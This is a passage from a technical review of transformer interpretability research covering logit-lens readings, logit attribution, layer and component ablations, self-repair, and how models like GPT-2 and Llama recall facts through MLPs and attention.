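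The test uses only the weights, so it assumes that an active neuron has a positive activation. This is mostly true in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the gated MLPs in Llama and Qwen can give a neuron a large negative activation, which turns promotion into suppression. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activations. The labels are therefore less reliable for the Llama and Qwen models in the sample.

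The test also relies on the logit lens's assumption about coding. If an early neuron promotes "Paris" only through how later layers process its output, the test would count it as neither type. Finding few prediction neurons in early layers therefore shows that few early neurons act on the vocabulary directly, but it doesn't show that early neurons have little influence on the prediction.

Lad and colleagues also note that the KL divergence falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common. This relationship is less clear between models. The best of Microsoft's Phi models have 5 to 8 times the density of prediction neurons in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times that in Pythia. GPT-2 therefore has, if anything, a lower density than Pythia, yet its KL divergence falls more steeply.

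To test whether prediction and suppression neurons work together, researchers trained probes on 32 of them from GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing", given the text before it. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. This makes sense because a neuron that makes "-ing" less likely helps predict when "-ing" won't come. Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single one, and sometimes better than the model.

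This is only modest evidence that the model itself combines these neurons. Probes usually do better with more inputs, and this one only made a yes-or-no prediction, while the model predicts which of about 50,000 tokens comes next.

### Running late layers twice

If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them again should sharpen it more. Lad and colleagues tested this by running each of five neighboring layers twice in a row. Repeating layers in the second half of the model consistently lowered the final entropy. Repeating layers at around 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on standard benchmarks.

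Lower entropy alone would not mean much, because multiplying every logit by 1.5 also lowers entropy without changing the ranking of the tokens. The benchmark scores are more informative, because for a one-token answer, scaling alone can't turn a wrong first choice into a right one. The repeated layers may therefore do more than raise the model's confidence. But the experiment repeats whole layers, including attention, so it can't show that suppression neurons cause the effect. Repeating only those neurons' contributions would test this more directly.

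### Reading attention and MLP outputs separately

All of these readings use the stream after a whole block, which combines attention and the MLP. The 2023 forum post *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* applies the lens to the two outputs separately as well. Its main example is the last token of "The capital of Germany is", in a model with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

| Layer | What the lens shows |
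|---|---|
| 0 | "nt", which often follows "is" (as in "isn't") |
| 11 | Words and word parts for "city" in other languages |
| 14 | Relevant words in English |
| 19 | "Capital" and "Germany" begin to combine into "Berlin" |
| 20–24 | "Berlin" rises from under 1% to 96% |
| 25–31 | "Berlin" falls somewhat as other continuations gain |

Entropy falls in the late layers on average, but it rises in the last row because "The capital of Germany is" can also continue with "a", "the" or "home".

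Reading the attention output separately can reveal content that the stream as a whole doesn't show. On several prompts, the attention output at layer 24 carried tokens for countries and places even when the answer had nothing to do with them. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it pointed to Hawaii, but the model went on to write about eating pineapples fresh and cooking with them. This probably wouldn't have shown up in a reading of the whole block, because the rest of the stream outweighed it.

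The readings also helped predict where an intervention would work. Relevant words first appeared at layer 14, so the author added attention activations from "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" to that layer's attention output. The model then named Paris as the capital of Germany. Adding them one layer earlier produced only "the most popular city in the world". This is a single example, but it suggests that the model uses at least some of what the lens shows in the attention output.

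Applying the lens to a single output hides the output's size, because the output is normalized first. In the toy model from the start of this section, suppose attention adds (0, 0.1) to the early state (8, 6). The lens normalizes this output to (0, 1) and gives "Paris" a probability of 99%, but adding the output to the stream raises that probability only from 11.8% to 13.1%.

One way to avoid this is to read the stream just before attention and again just before the MLP, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does to find where models lose the correct answer in letter-counting tasks. The change between the two readings shows the actual size of attention's effect. This method works only in sequential models (section 1).

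### Credit for outputs that later layers erase

Another option is direct logit attribution, which splits the final logit of a token into one term per component. The final stream is a sum, so if r is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and h₀ is the embedding, the logit (leaving out normalization) is

```
logit = r · h₀  +  sum over blocks of ( r · a  +  r · m )
```

as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) lays out. Dividing each term by the length of the final stream accounts for most of the normalization. In the toy model, an attention output of (0, 0.1) would add only 0.1 to the final logit of 8 for "Paris".

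The terms add up correctly, but they are a poor basis for comparing early and late layers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RACE* that late layers score highly because their outputs are already coded much like the model's final output. An early component may build a feature that the answer depends on and still score near zero, because a later component has to turn that feature into a token.

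Early components can also get too much credit, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. They tracked the output of one head in layer 0 by measuring how much of it remained in the stream. With b for the head's output and h for the stream, the measure is

```
share remaining = (h · b) / |b|²
```

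Nearly all of the earlier head's output remains through layer 1. In layer 2, six of the eight attention heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 90% of that output. To test whether these six heads respond to the earlier head, Janiak and colleagues removed its output from the information the six heads copy. With this change, 91% of the earlier head's output remained after attention in layer 2, compared with 12% normally.

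Attribution counts an early head's output and its later removal as separate contributions. If the early head adds 3 to the logit for "bottom" and later heads remove 2.7 of that, the early head looks like a major cause of the prediction, even though only 0.3 of its direct effect remains.

Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution gives the layer-0 head substantial credit for favoring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with inputs from 300 unrelated texts, its credit stayed about the same, so the head can't be using the prompt to choose the word. The credit of other high-scoring heads changed greatly under the same test.

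The example covers one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. Cancellation more broadly seems to be widespread. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token total a median of seven times the net contribution in its favor. Much of this may be routine maintenance of the residual stream rather than erasure of particular outputs. Either way, a large term in the sum can have little to do with the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing attributions on varied prompts and combining them with activation patching, which also captures a component's indirect effects through later layers.

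## Switching attention or MLPs off at different depths

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading activations, which can show that layer 20 pushes the residual stream toward "Berlin" but not whether the model would have answered "Berlin" without that layer. Researchers test this by switching parts of the model off. These experiments broadly suggest that language models perform nearly as well without attention in their late layers, but not without it in their early ones, and that removing attention does less damage than removing MLPs. There are clear exceptions, and some of the apparent damage comes from the way researchers switch a component off.

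### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues tested two changes on each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. One was deleting the layer, which leaves the residual stream unchanged, as if the layer's attention and MLP had both output zeros. The other was swapping the layer with the one above it, so that the two run in reverse order.

Neither change did much harm away from the two ends of the model. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. But these figures are for one token at a time. If each token's prediction changed independently, a model that keeps 95% of its top predictions would reproduce a 20-token continuation exactly only about 36% of the time.

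The first layer was indispensable in every model. Deleting or swapping it spread the probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. To see why, write F(h) and G(h) for what two neighboring layers add to a stream h:

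```
normal order:  h + F(h) + G(h + F(h))
swapped:       h + G(h) + F(h + G(h))
F deleted:     h + G(h)
```

If each layer adds nearly the same vector whether or not the other has run, the first two lines are nearly equal, but the third still lacks F's output. The mild effect of swapping neighboring middle layers therefore suggests that they depend little on each other, even if each does something useful.

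The damage at the first layer is one reason Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the embedding (section 4). But some of the damage may come from the loss of attention sinks rather than of information about words. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the sinks by removing the first MLP's output at the first token alone. Deleting the layer at every token except the first would separate the two effects.

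### The current token and later tokens

A layer's output at one token can help to predict the next token, and later tokens can also draw on it through attention. Csordás and colleagues separated these two uses in Llama 3.1 70B. They first skipped one layer at every token and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. With c for a later layer's normal contribution (attention plus MLP) and c* for its contribution after the skip, the measure is

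```
relative change = |c − c*| / |c|
```

If a layer normally adds (0, 2) but adds (0, 1) after the skip, the relative change is 0.5. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a deep computation might need some layers only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the contributions of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet late layers matter about as much as early ones for the current prediction (section 2). The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other.

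The second test skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed the computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a layer in the first half did.

The design guarantees some decline with depth, because a change at an earlier token can reach a later one only through attention in a higher layer. In an 80-layer model numbered from layer 0, a change in layer 10 has 69 layers above it, a change in layer 70 has nine, and a change in the last layer has none. But the number of higher layers falls steadily with depth, so it can't by itself explain a sharp difference between the model's two halves.

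Another of their tests replaced the residual stream at a single token with an average state, one layer at a time, to find out how long the model keeps using that token. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, every token stayed important until about the middle of the model. The result was less clear for a question that required two facts, but the second half of the model again had little effect.

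### Noise, freezing and skipped attention

Skipping whole layers can't show whether attention or the MLP is responsible. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, looked at attention specifically, in four models with six or seven billion parameters. They used four manipulations:

- **Noise** replaces the states of all earlier tokens at one layer with random vectors of the same length, or shuffles the entries of each state.
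- **Freezing** stops updating the earlier tokens at a chosen layer, so that all higher layers attend to their old states.
- **Patching** replaces the state of "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with the state of "France" from another prompt.
- **Skipping** removes attention from a chosen layer upward and leaves the MLPs running.

Freezing tests whether the earlier tokens need more processing, and noise tests whether the current token still needs anything from them. Skipping attention also removes whatever it draws from the current token itself.

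The table shows the layer, out of 32, from which each manipulation left accuracy roughly unchanged. The capitals test has 194 questions. The arithmetic test involves adding and subtracting single digits, and each SQuAD question has its answer in a given paragraph.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | About 15 | About 20–25 | About 20–25 |
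| Arithmetic | Llemma | 16 | Last 10% of layers | Never |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 18 or 20 | 25–27 | 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | Never fully | Never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | Never | Never |

The paper gives both 18 and 20 as the layer from which Llama 2 tolerates freezing on SQuAD. Effectively all of the manipulations hurt Mistral on SQuAD, since freezing becomes harmless only when almost no layers are left to freeze. When summarizing news articles, Llama 2 tolerates freezing from about layer 20, but noise clearly lowers its scores.

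Patching had an equally clear turning point two thirds of the way up the model. Below it, replacing "Italy" with "France" changed the answer to Paris. Above it, the model still answered Rome, presumably because information about the country had already reached the last token.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. That description fits the capitals questions well, since each depends on a single name. It fits SQuAD less well, perhaps because the model has to find its answer in a paragraph and copy it. But Llama 2 and Mistral have the same number of layers and did the same task, so the task alone can't explain why Mistral needed the earlier tokens in later layers than Llama 2 did.

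### Does arithmetic need late attention?

On arithmetic, Llemma did about as well as usual with random vectors in place of the earlier tokens in the last 10% of layers, so attention there can't be retrieving anything essential from those tokens. Yet removing attention reduced accuracy to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention in all its layers. If that were the whole explanation, the random vectors should have reduced accuracy just as much. Attention may instead supply something that doesn't come from the other tokens, such as a constant vector that later components rely on.

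Llama 3 8B does not need late attention for addition. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested sums of up to three digits, which the model can answer with a single token. On problems that the intact model solved, setting all attention outputs to zero from layer 18 of 32 (numbered from 1) onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher. Starting at layer 17 reduced it to about zero. The paper's text places this boundary one layer lower than its table does.

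Patching gave a matching result. When Yan replaced the last token's state with the one from a different sum, the model never gave the other sum's answer if the swap was made at layer 16 or earlier, but always did from layer 17 on. *All for One* (2025) describes a similar pattern in mental arithmetic, where the last token receives information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers and the main computation comes later.

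Arithmetic itself therefore doesn't require late attention, but an answer of several tokens might, because the model has to gather information again for each new token. Yan lists this as a limitation of the one-token test.

### Zero is not a neutral replacement

Setting outputs to zero did no harm in Yan's late layers, but it can make a component look more important than it is. Suppose the residual stream is (0, 1) and a component adds (3, 0.1) on some texts and (3, −0.1) on others. The next component receives the sum scaled to length 1.

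| What the component adds | Second coordinate after scaling |
|---|---|
| Its normal output | 0.34 or 0.29 |
| Its average output, (3, 0) | 0.32 |
| Zero | 1.00 |

Replacing a component's output with its average removes everything that depends on the text and barely changes what the next component receives. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant 3, so the next component receives a value about three times as large as any it normally gets. A large change in the prediction would then show only that later components depend on the constant.

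*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found a case like this by splitting a model's weights into small parts and tracing which of them produce a prediction of ">". One part in layer 3's attention output acts like a constant. Removing all the other traced parts lowered the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the constant-like part essentially destroyed the prediction. Layer 2 has a similar part, but keeping only that part reduced the probability to below 0.001 in a harsher version of the test. Zeroing either layer's whole attention output would probably ruin the prediction, but only in layer 2 would the main reason be lost information about the text.

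Two alternatives are to replace an output with its average over a set of reference texts or with the output from a different text. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both remove the information that varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant. So an average over arithmetic problems could preserve the information that the answer is a number, while an average over general text would mostly lose it.

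*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, so any remaining damage is less likely to come from a poor choice of replacement.

The choice between zeros and averages affects results in practice. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to find small sets of components that can do a task alone. It had to keep more components to maintain performance when it replaced the discarded ones with zeros than when it used averages. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) avoids zeros for the same reason.

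Gentler replacements don't completely remove the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of editing activations, and all three produced states unlike those the model normally reaches. One of them, which only shifts activations along an average difference, can produce such states even when the model behaves as intended. So even when the output is right, the model may not have reached it in its usual way.

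Lad and colleagues set the deleted outputs to zero, so their depth profile may partly reflect where layers add large constants, as well as where they add information.

### The first attention component

The same caution applies to attention in the first layer, which appears unusually important. *First Attentions Last* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) removed the attention components of several models one at a time and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

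| Model | Intact | Without the first attention | Average without one later attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 34.37 | 4.37 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 1.80 | 4.56 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.12 | 40.94 | 24.75 |

Kim and colleagues divide the third column by the fourth and report that the first attention component matters 7.9 times as much as later ones in Llama 2 7B. This ratio is unreliable because the fourth column's average of 4.37 would mean that removing a later attention component greatly improves the model. That figure more likely reflects an error or a difference in test data. Comparing with the intact model is more useful, and removing the first attention component more than quadruples that model's perplexity.

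The role of the first attention is less clear. Busigin and Pinter found that in the same model, Llama 2 7B, patching anything before layer 1 did not help join the pieces of a split word (section 4). The first attention must therefore matter for some other reason. It could supply a constant that the first MLP depends on. Replacing the attention's output with its average would test this.

### Stopping attention or MLPs from one layer onward

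In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026), Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa directly compared attention with MLPs in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. "Attention-stop" sets all attention outputs to zero from a chosen layer upward, and "MLP-stop" does the same for MLP outputs. Because Pythia's blocks are parallel, stopping one component doesn't directly change the other's input in the same block.

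The table shows part of their results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when". Rank is the new position of the token that the intact model ranked first, so 1 means no change.

| First stopped layer | Rank, attention-stop | Rank, MLP-stop | Entropy change, attention-stop | Entropy change, MLP-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
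| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of the final token depends more directly on MLPs than on attention. On this prompt, the ranks support that only when the stop begins in roughly the first five layers. When it begins between layers 10 and 16, attention-stop worsens the rank more than MLP-stop does. However, MLP-stop changes the entropy more in every row but the first. In this example, the late MLPs therefore seem to affect the spread of probability more than which token ranks first.

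The rows also differ in how many components they switch off. Stopping at layer 4 switches off 20 components and stopping at layer 20 only four, so the damage would tend to shrink with later stops even if every layer mattered equally. Removing one component at a time avoids this problem, but it can miss information that two layers both supply. If either layer is enough alone, the prediction suffers only when both are removed.

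A variant of attention-stop spares the last token, so that its attention keeps running. Nishikawa and colleagues used this to study when the prediction at an earlier token settles. They define a critical depth as the first layer from which a stop no longer changes the output by more than some tolerance, but they never set a numerical tolerance. The choice would matter a lot. For the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", their entropy figures give these critical depths:

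| Tolerance | "recognition" | "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Layer 18 | Layer 18 |
| 0.7 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 |

The two tokens settle at the same layer under the stricter tolerance but six layers apart under the looser one. The paper shows results for only two prompts in one small model, and it doesn't compare replacing activations with zeros to replacing them with averages. Its results support the idea that removing attention does less harm in late layers than in early ones, but they don't establish a precise depth at which attention stops mattering.

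### Which component a model can spare

Work on making models cheaper offers a larger test of attention against MLPs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) quotes results for the removal of eight attention components or eight MLPs, with accuracy averaged over several tasks:

| Model | Intact | Without 8 attention components | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| Llama | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

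Researchers usually remove the components that change their input least, rather than choosing them by depth. The figures therefore show that at least eight attention components can be removed from these models with little harm, but not that this is true of any eight.

The result reverses in a model trained for search, so which components are redundant may depend on what the model is used for. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral that turns a text into a single vector so that similar texts can be found. Removing 16 attention components brought its scores close to zero on several datasets, while removing 8 or 16 MLPs left it moderately effective. This may be because a search model has to gather a whole text into one vector, whereas predicting the next token often requires less of the text.

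Middle layers aren't always expendable either. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) examined Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space components, which also carry information between tokens. Removing either component from the early third of the model generally did more damage than removing it from the late third. But removing attention from the middle third reduced the score on grade-school maths problems to zero. This is a much larger cut than deleting one layer, so it doesn't contradict the robustness that Lad and colleagues found. It does show how much that robustness can depend on the task and the number of layers removed.

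### When later components make up for the loss

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because later components may compensate, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another could take over some of its effect. It also found late MLPs that normally reduce the probability of the most likely token.

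The second finding shows how self-repair can happen without any backup component. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and a later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 1. The direct effect of the head is 3. Removing it also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 2:

```
self-repair = direct effect − fall in the final logit = 3 − 2 = 1
```

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for self-repair across ordinary text by replacing the outputs of single heads with outputs from other texts. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. They traced part of it to a small set of MLP neurons that erase earlier outputs, much like the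 subtraction in the example.

Self-repair complicates comparisons between depths. Only the final readout comes after the last MLP, so no component can compensate for its loss, whereas many components come after a middle layer. The mild effect of deleting a middle layer could therefore mean that the layer does little, or that later layers make up for much of what it did. Measuring the direct effect as well as the final change helps to tell these apart, although direct effects have their own limits (section 5).

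### What a model needs when it trains without a component

All of these experiments test models that were trained with every component in place. Such a model may depend heavily on a connection that it could have done without if it had been trained without it. For example, Kim and colleagues took trained sequential models and cut the link from attention to the MLP in every block, but let attention continue adding to the stream. This effectively turned the blocks into parallel ones. Perplexity rose from 7.39 to 892 in Llama 2 7B and from 1.80 to 37 in CodeLlama 34B.

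They also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch with only the first of these links. It reached a perplexity of 17.98, compared with 17.75 for the standard design. The models are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model seems to depend on the link far more if it was trained with it.

Training experiments can also test directly where attention and MLPs are most useful. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) trained models with attention and MLP components in random order. On average, the better language models had more attention near the bottom and more MLPs near the top. This led to the "sandwich" design, which starts with a run of attention components and ends with a run of MLPs. Sandwich models predicted text better than models with the standard order, with no extra parameters, memory or time.

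For translation, though, the order of the components hardly seemed to matter. Sandwich models translated no better than standard ones, and even models with all their attention below all their MLPs did as well as the standard ones.

*ShishuLM* (2025) later left attention out of the top layers of two small language models, with 125 and 350 million parameters. The models performed worse until extra MLPs near the top restored the original parameter count. They then matched or slightly beat the standard design with about two thirds of the attention components left, but performance fell significantly with fewer than about half.

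## Recalling a fact: MLPs early, attention late

Factual recall seems to reverse the order of the sandwich models, which put extra attention near the bottom and extra MLPs near the top. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model first uses early MLPs to add facts about the company, then uses attention in higher layers to bring the owner's name to the end of the prompt. The two orders are compatible because the MLPs and attention involved in this recall work at different tokens.

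Early attention is also needed, because it must join "Beats" and "Music" before an MLP can recall anything about the company (section 4). *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates the sequence with an idealized example. One attention head moves "Michael" to the token "Jordan", an MLP there recalls basketball, and another head moves basketball to the last token.

### Causal tracing

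The evidence for the early MLPs began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who used a form of patching called causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, on each one in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model was likely to get the answer wrong.
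3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

With P for the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle", they compared two differences:

```
total effect    = P(clean)    − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)
```

If the three probabilities are 0.92, 0.02 and 0.32, the total effect is 0.90 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring a single activation recovers a third of the probability lost to the noise.

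On average, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At this "early site", restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at a "late site", at the last token of the prompt in the last layers. The early site was the main discovery, since some late site is inevitable when restoring the last token's final state restores the prediction completely.

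Another test showed that the early site depends on MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead did not cause this change. Restoring a state in a low layer therefore seems to help only because the MLPs above it turn the name into something more useful.

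The size of the MLP peak depends a lot on the method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the test on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. The peak near layer 16 was two to five times as high with noise, and it was no longer prominent with swapped names. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, though their evidence comes from another task and a smaller model. A swapped name also introduces a competing answer, "Rome", which the restored outputs must outweigh. Restoring several neighboring MLPs at once, as Meng and colleagues did, sharpens the peak further.

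### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. To trace that route, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen tokens. They studied the same 48-block GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 28-block model with parallel blocks, testing each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps.

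**The subject gains attributes.** Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". Zeroing the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

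**The relation reaches the last token.** Blocking attention from the last token, "by", to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35–45% when done in the most sensitive layers. Each block covered a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J.

**Attention extracts the answer.** Blocking attention from the last token to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. The effect was largest in the middle and upper layers, above the layers where blocking attention to the relation mattered most.

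These percentages are relative falls in probability, not in accuracy. A fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is 60%, but the model may still rank "Apple" first. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time because information can otherwise get through in a neighboring layer. Some information may still have moved before the first blocked layer, so the falls probably understate how much the last token depends on the subject.

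Applying the logit lens to each attention output at the last token shows what information attention brings there. For 68.2% of prompts, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the rate for attention outputs to 30.2%. When the lens was applied to the subject's representation, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than copy the subject's strongest attribute.

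Some attention heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, the weights of some head already linked one of the subject's tokens to that answer. The summary "MLPs store facts and attention moves them" is therefore useful but incomplete.

### The order depends on the token

The table combines these steps with the results on late layers from sections 5 and 6.

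| Depth | At "Music" | At "by" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Attention brings in "Beats", then MLPs add facts about the company | Attention starts to bring in the relation, "owned" |
| Middle to upper | Little that the answer still needs | Attention extracts "Apple" |
| Last | Almost nothing that can still reach "by" | MLPs adjust the prediction |

Within each column, attention comes before MLPs. The order "MLPs early, attention late" appears only when we follow the fact from "Music" to "by". An average over all tokens would mix the two columns and could hide both patterns.

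Part of this order follows from the design of transformers, because anything an MLP adds at "Music" can affect the prediction at "by" only through attention in a later layer. But a model could move the company's name to "by" first and look up the owner there. The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggest these models do much of the lookup at the subject.

The extraction is also late only compared with the enrichment of the subject, so attention can extract the answer before the layers where attention is no longer needed (section 6).

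### Do newer models recall facts the same way?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models, using 100 facts. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs at the subject's last token again had the largest effects. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts more in attention than in MLPs.

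One of the paper's own tests gives reason to doubt this. The test restored the subject's state but kept either attention or the MLPs at their corrupted values in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the benefit of restoring the state.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLPs kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
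| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues discount this test because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They rely more on a test in which they set outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention outputs substantially reduced the share of the top 50 predicted words that were related to the subject.

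However, early attention also assembles the subject's name, and the MLPs can't retrieve the right facts without the full name. All of these results therefore fit a simpler account, in which Qwen's attention assembles the name and its MLPs still supply most of the facts. The results also don't divide neatly by model family, since zeroing early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B too.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes similar roles for attention and MLPs in a model that fills in masked tokens. Restoring attention in layer 0 had an effect of 0.238, compared with 0.781 for restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 and 0.943 for restoring both. The paper considers these results consistent with the MLPs using the output of layer-0 attention to retrieve facts. But the separate effects add up to 1.019, slightly more than the joint effect, so the results don't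 show that the two components depend on each other. A better test would restore the attention while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values.

Some prompts also need late MLPs. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time, such as who leads a country in a given year, in four open models. It found two parallel routes. In one, the subject's last token takes in the year, and attention then reads the answer from that token. In the other, the prompt's last token draws on the year directly, and MLPs at that token turn it into a preference for the right answer. Most prompts used both routes, and the two contributions added up. Part of the recall can therefore happen in MLPs after attention has reached the last token, which refines the three-step account that *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*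 (2026) calls the "canonical picture".

### How many layers one fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked more closely at the enrichment of the subject in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 prompts per model. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the state of the name's tokens at one layer into every higher layer, which stopped any further processing of the name. They looked for the lowest layer at which they could do this and the model still answered "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

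Next, they tested which of the layers up to that point the model needed. They passed the name's state directly from one chosen layer to the next and gave the skipped layers states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. The model needed several layers for most facts, but 33.1% of the paths in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen could skip at least one. For more than 80% of facts in both models, they also found a different set of layers that worked. These sets were longer and ended deeper, at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

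It isn't clear whether the models use these alternatives in a normal run. The method also tests whole layers, so it can't separate attention from MLPs. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a fact is in one particular layer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the final state of the name to the higher layers, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts, so later tokens sometimes need the name's earlier states as well.

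Causal tracing can also locate the same fact at different layers when the prompt's wording changes. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are isolated examples, but an eight-layer difference is large for a method people use to choose a single layer to edit.

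### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues wanted to change facts as well as find them. Their editing method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix, W_out, as a memory. If k is the pattern of hidden neurons for "Space Needle", and v is an output that makes the model answer "Paris", ROME adds a small change ΔW so that

```
k · (W_out + ΔW) = v
```

while disturbing the outputs for other patterns as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for the idea that middle MLPs store facts.

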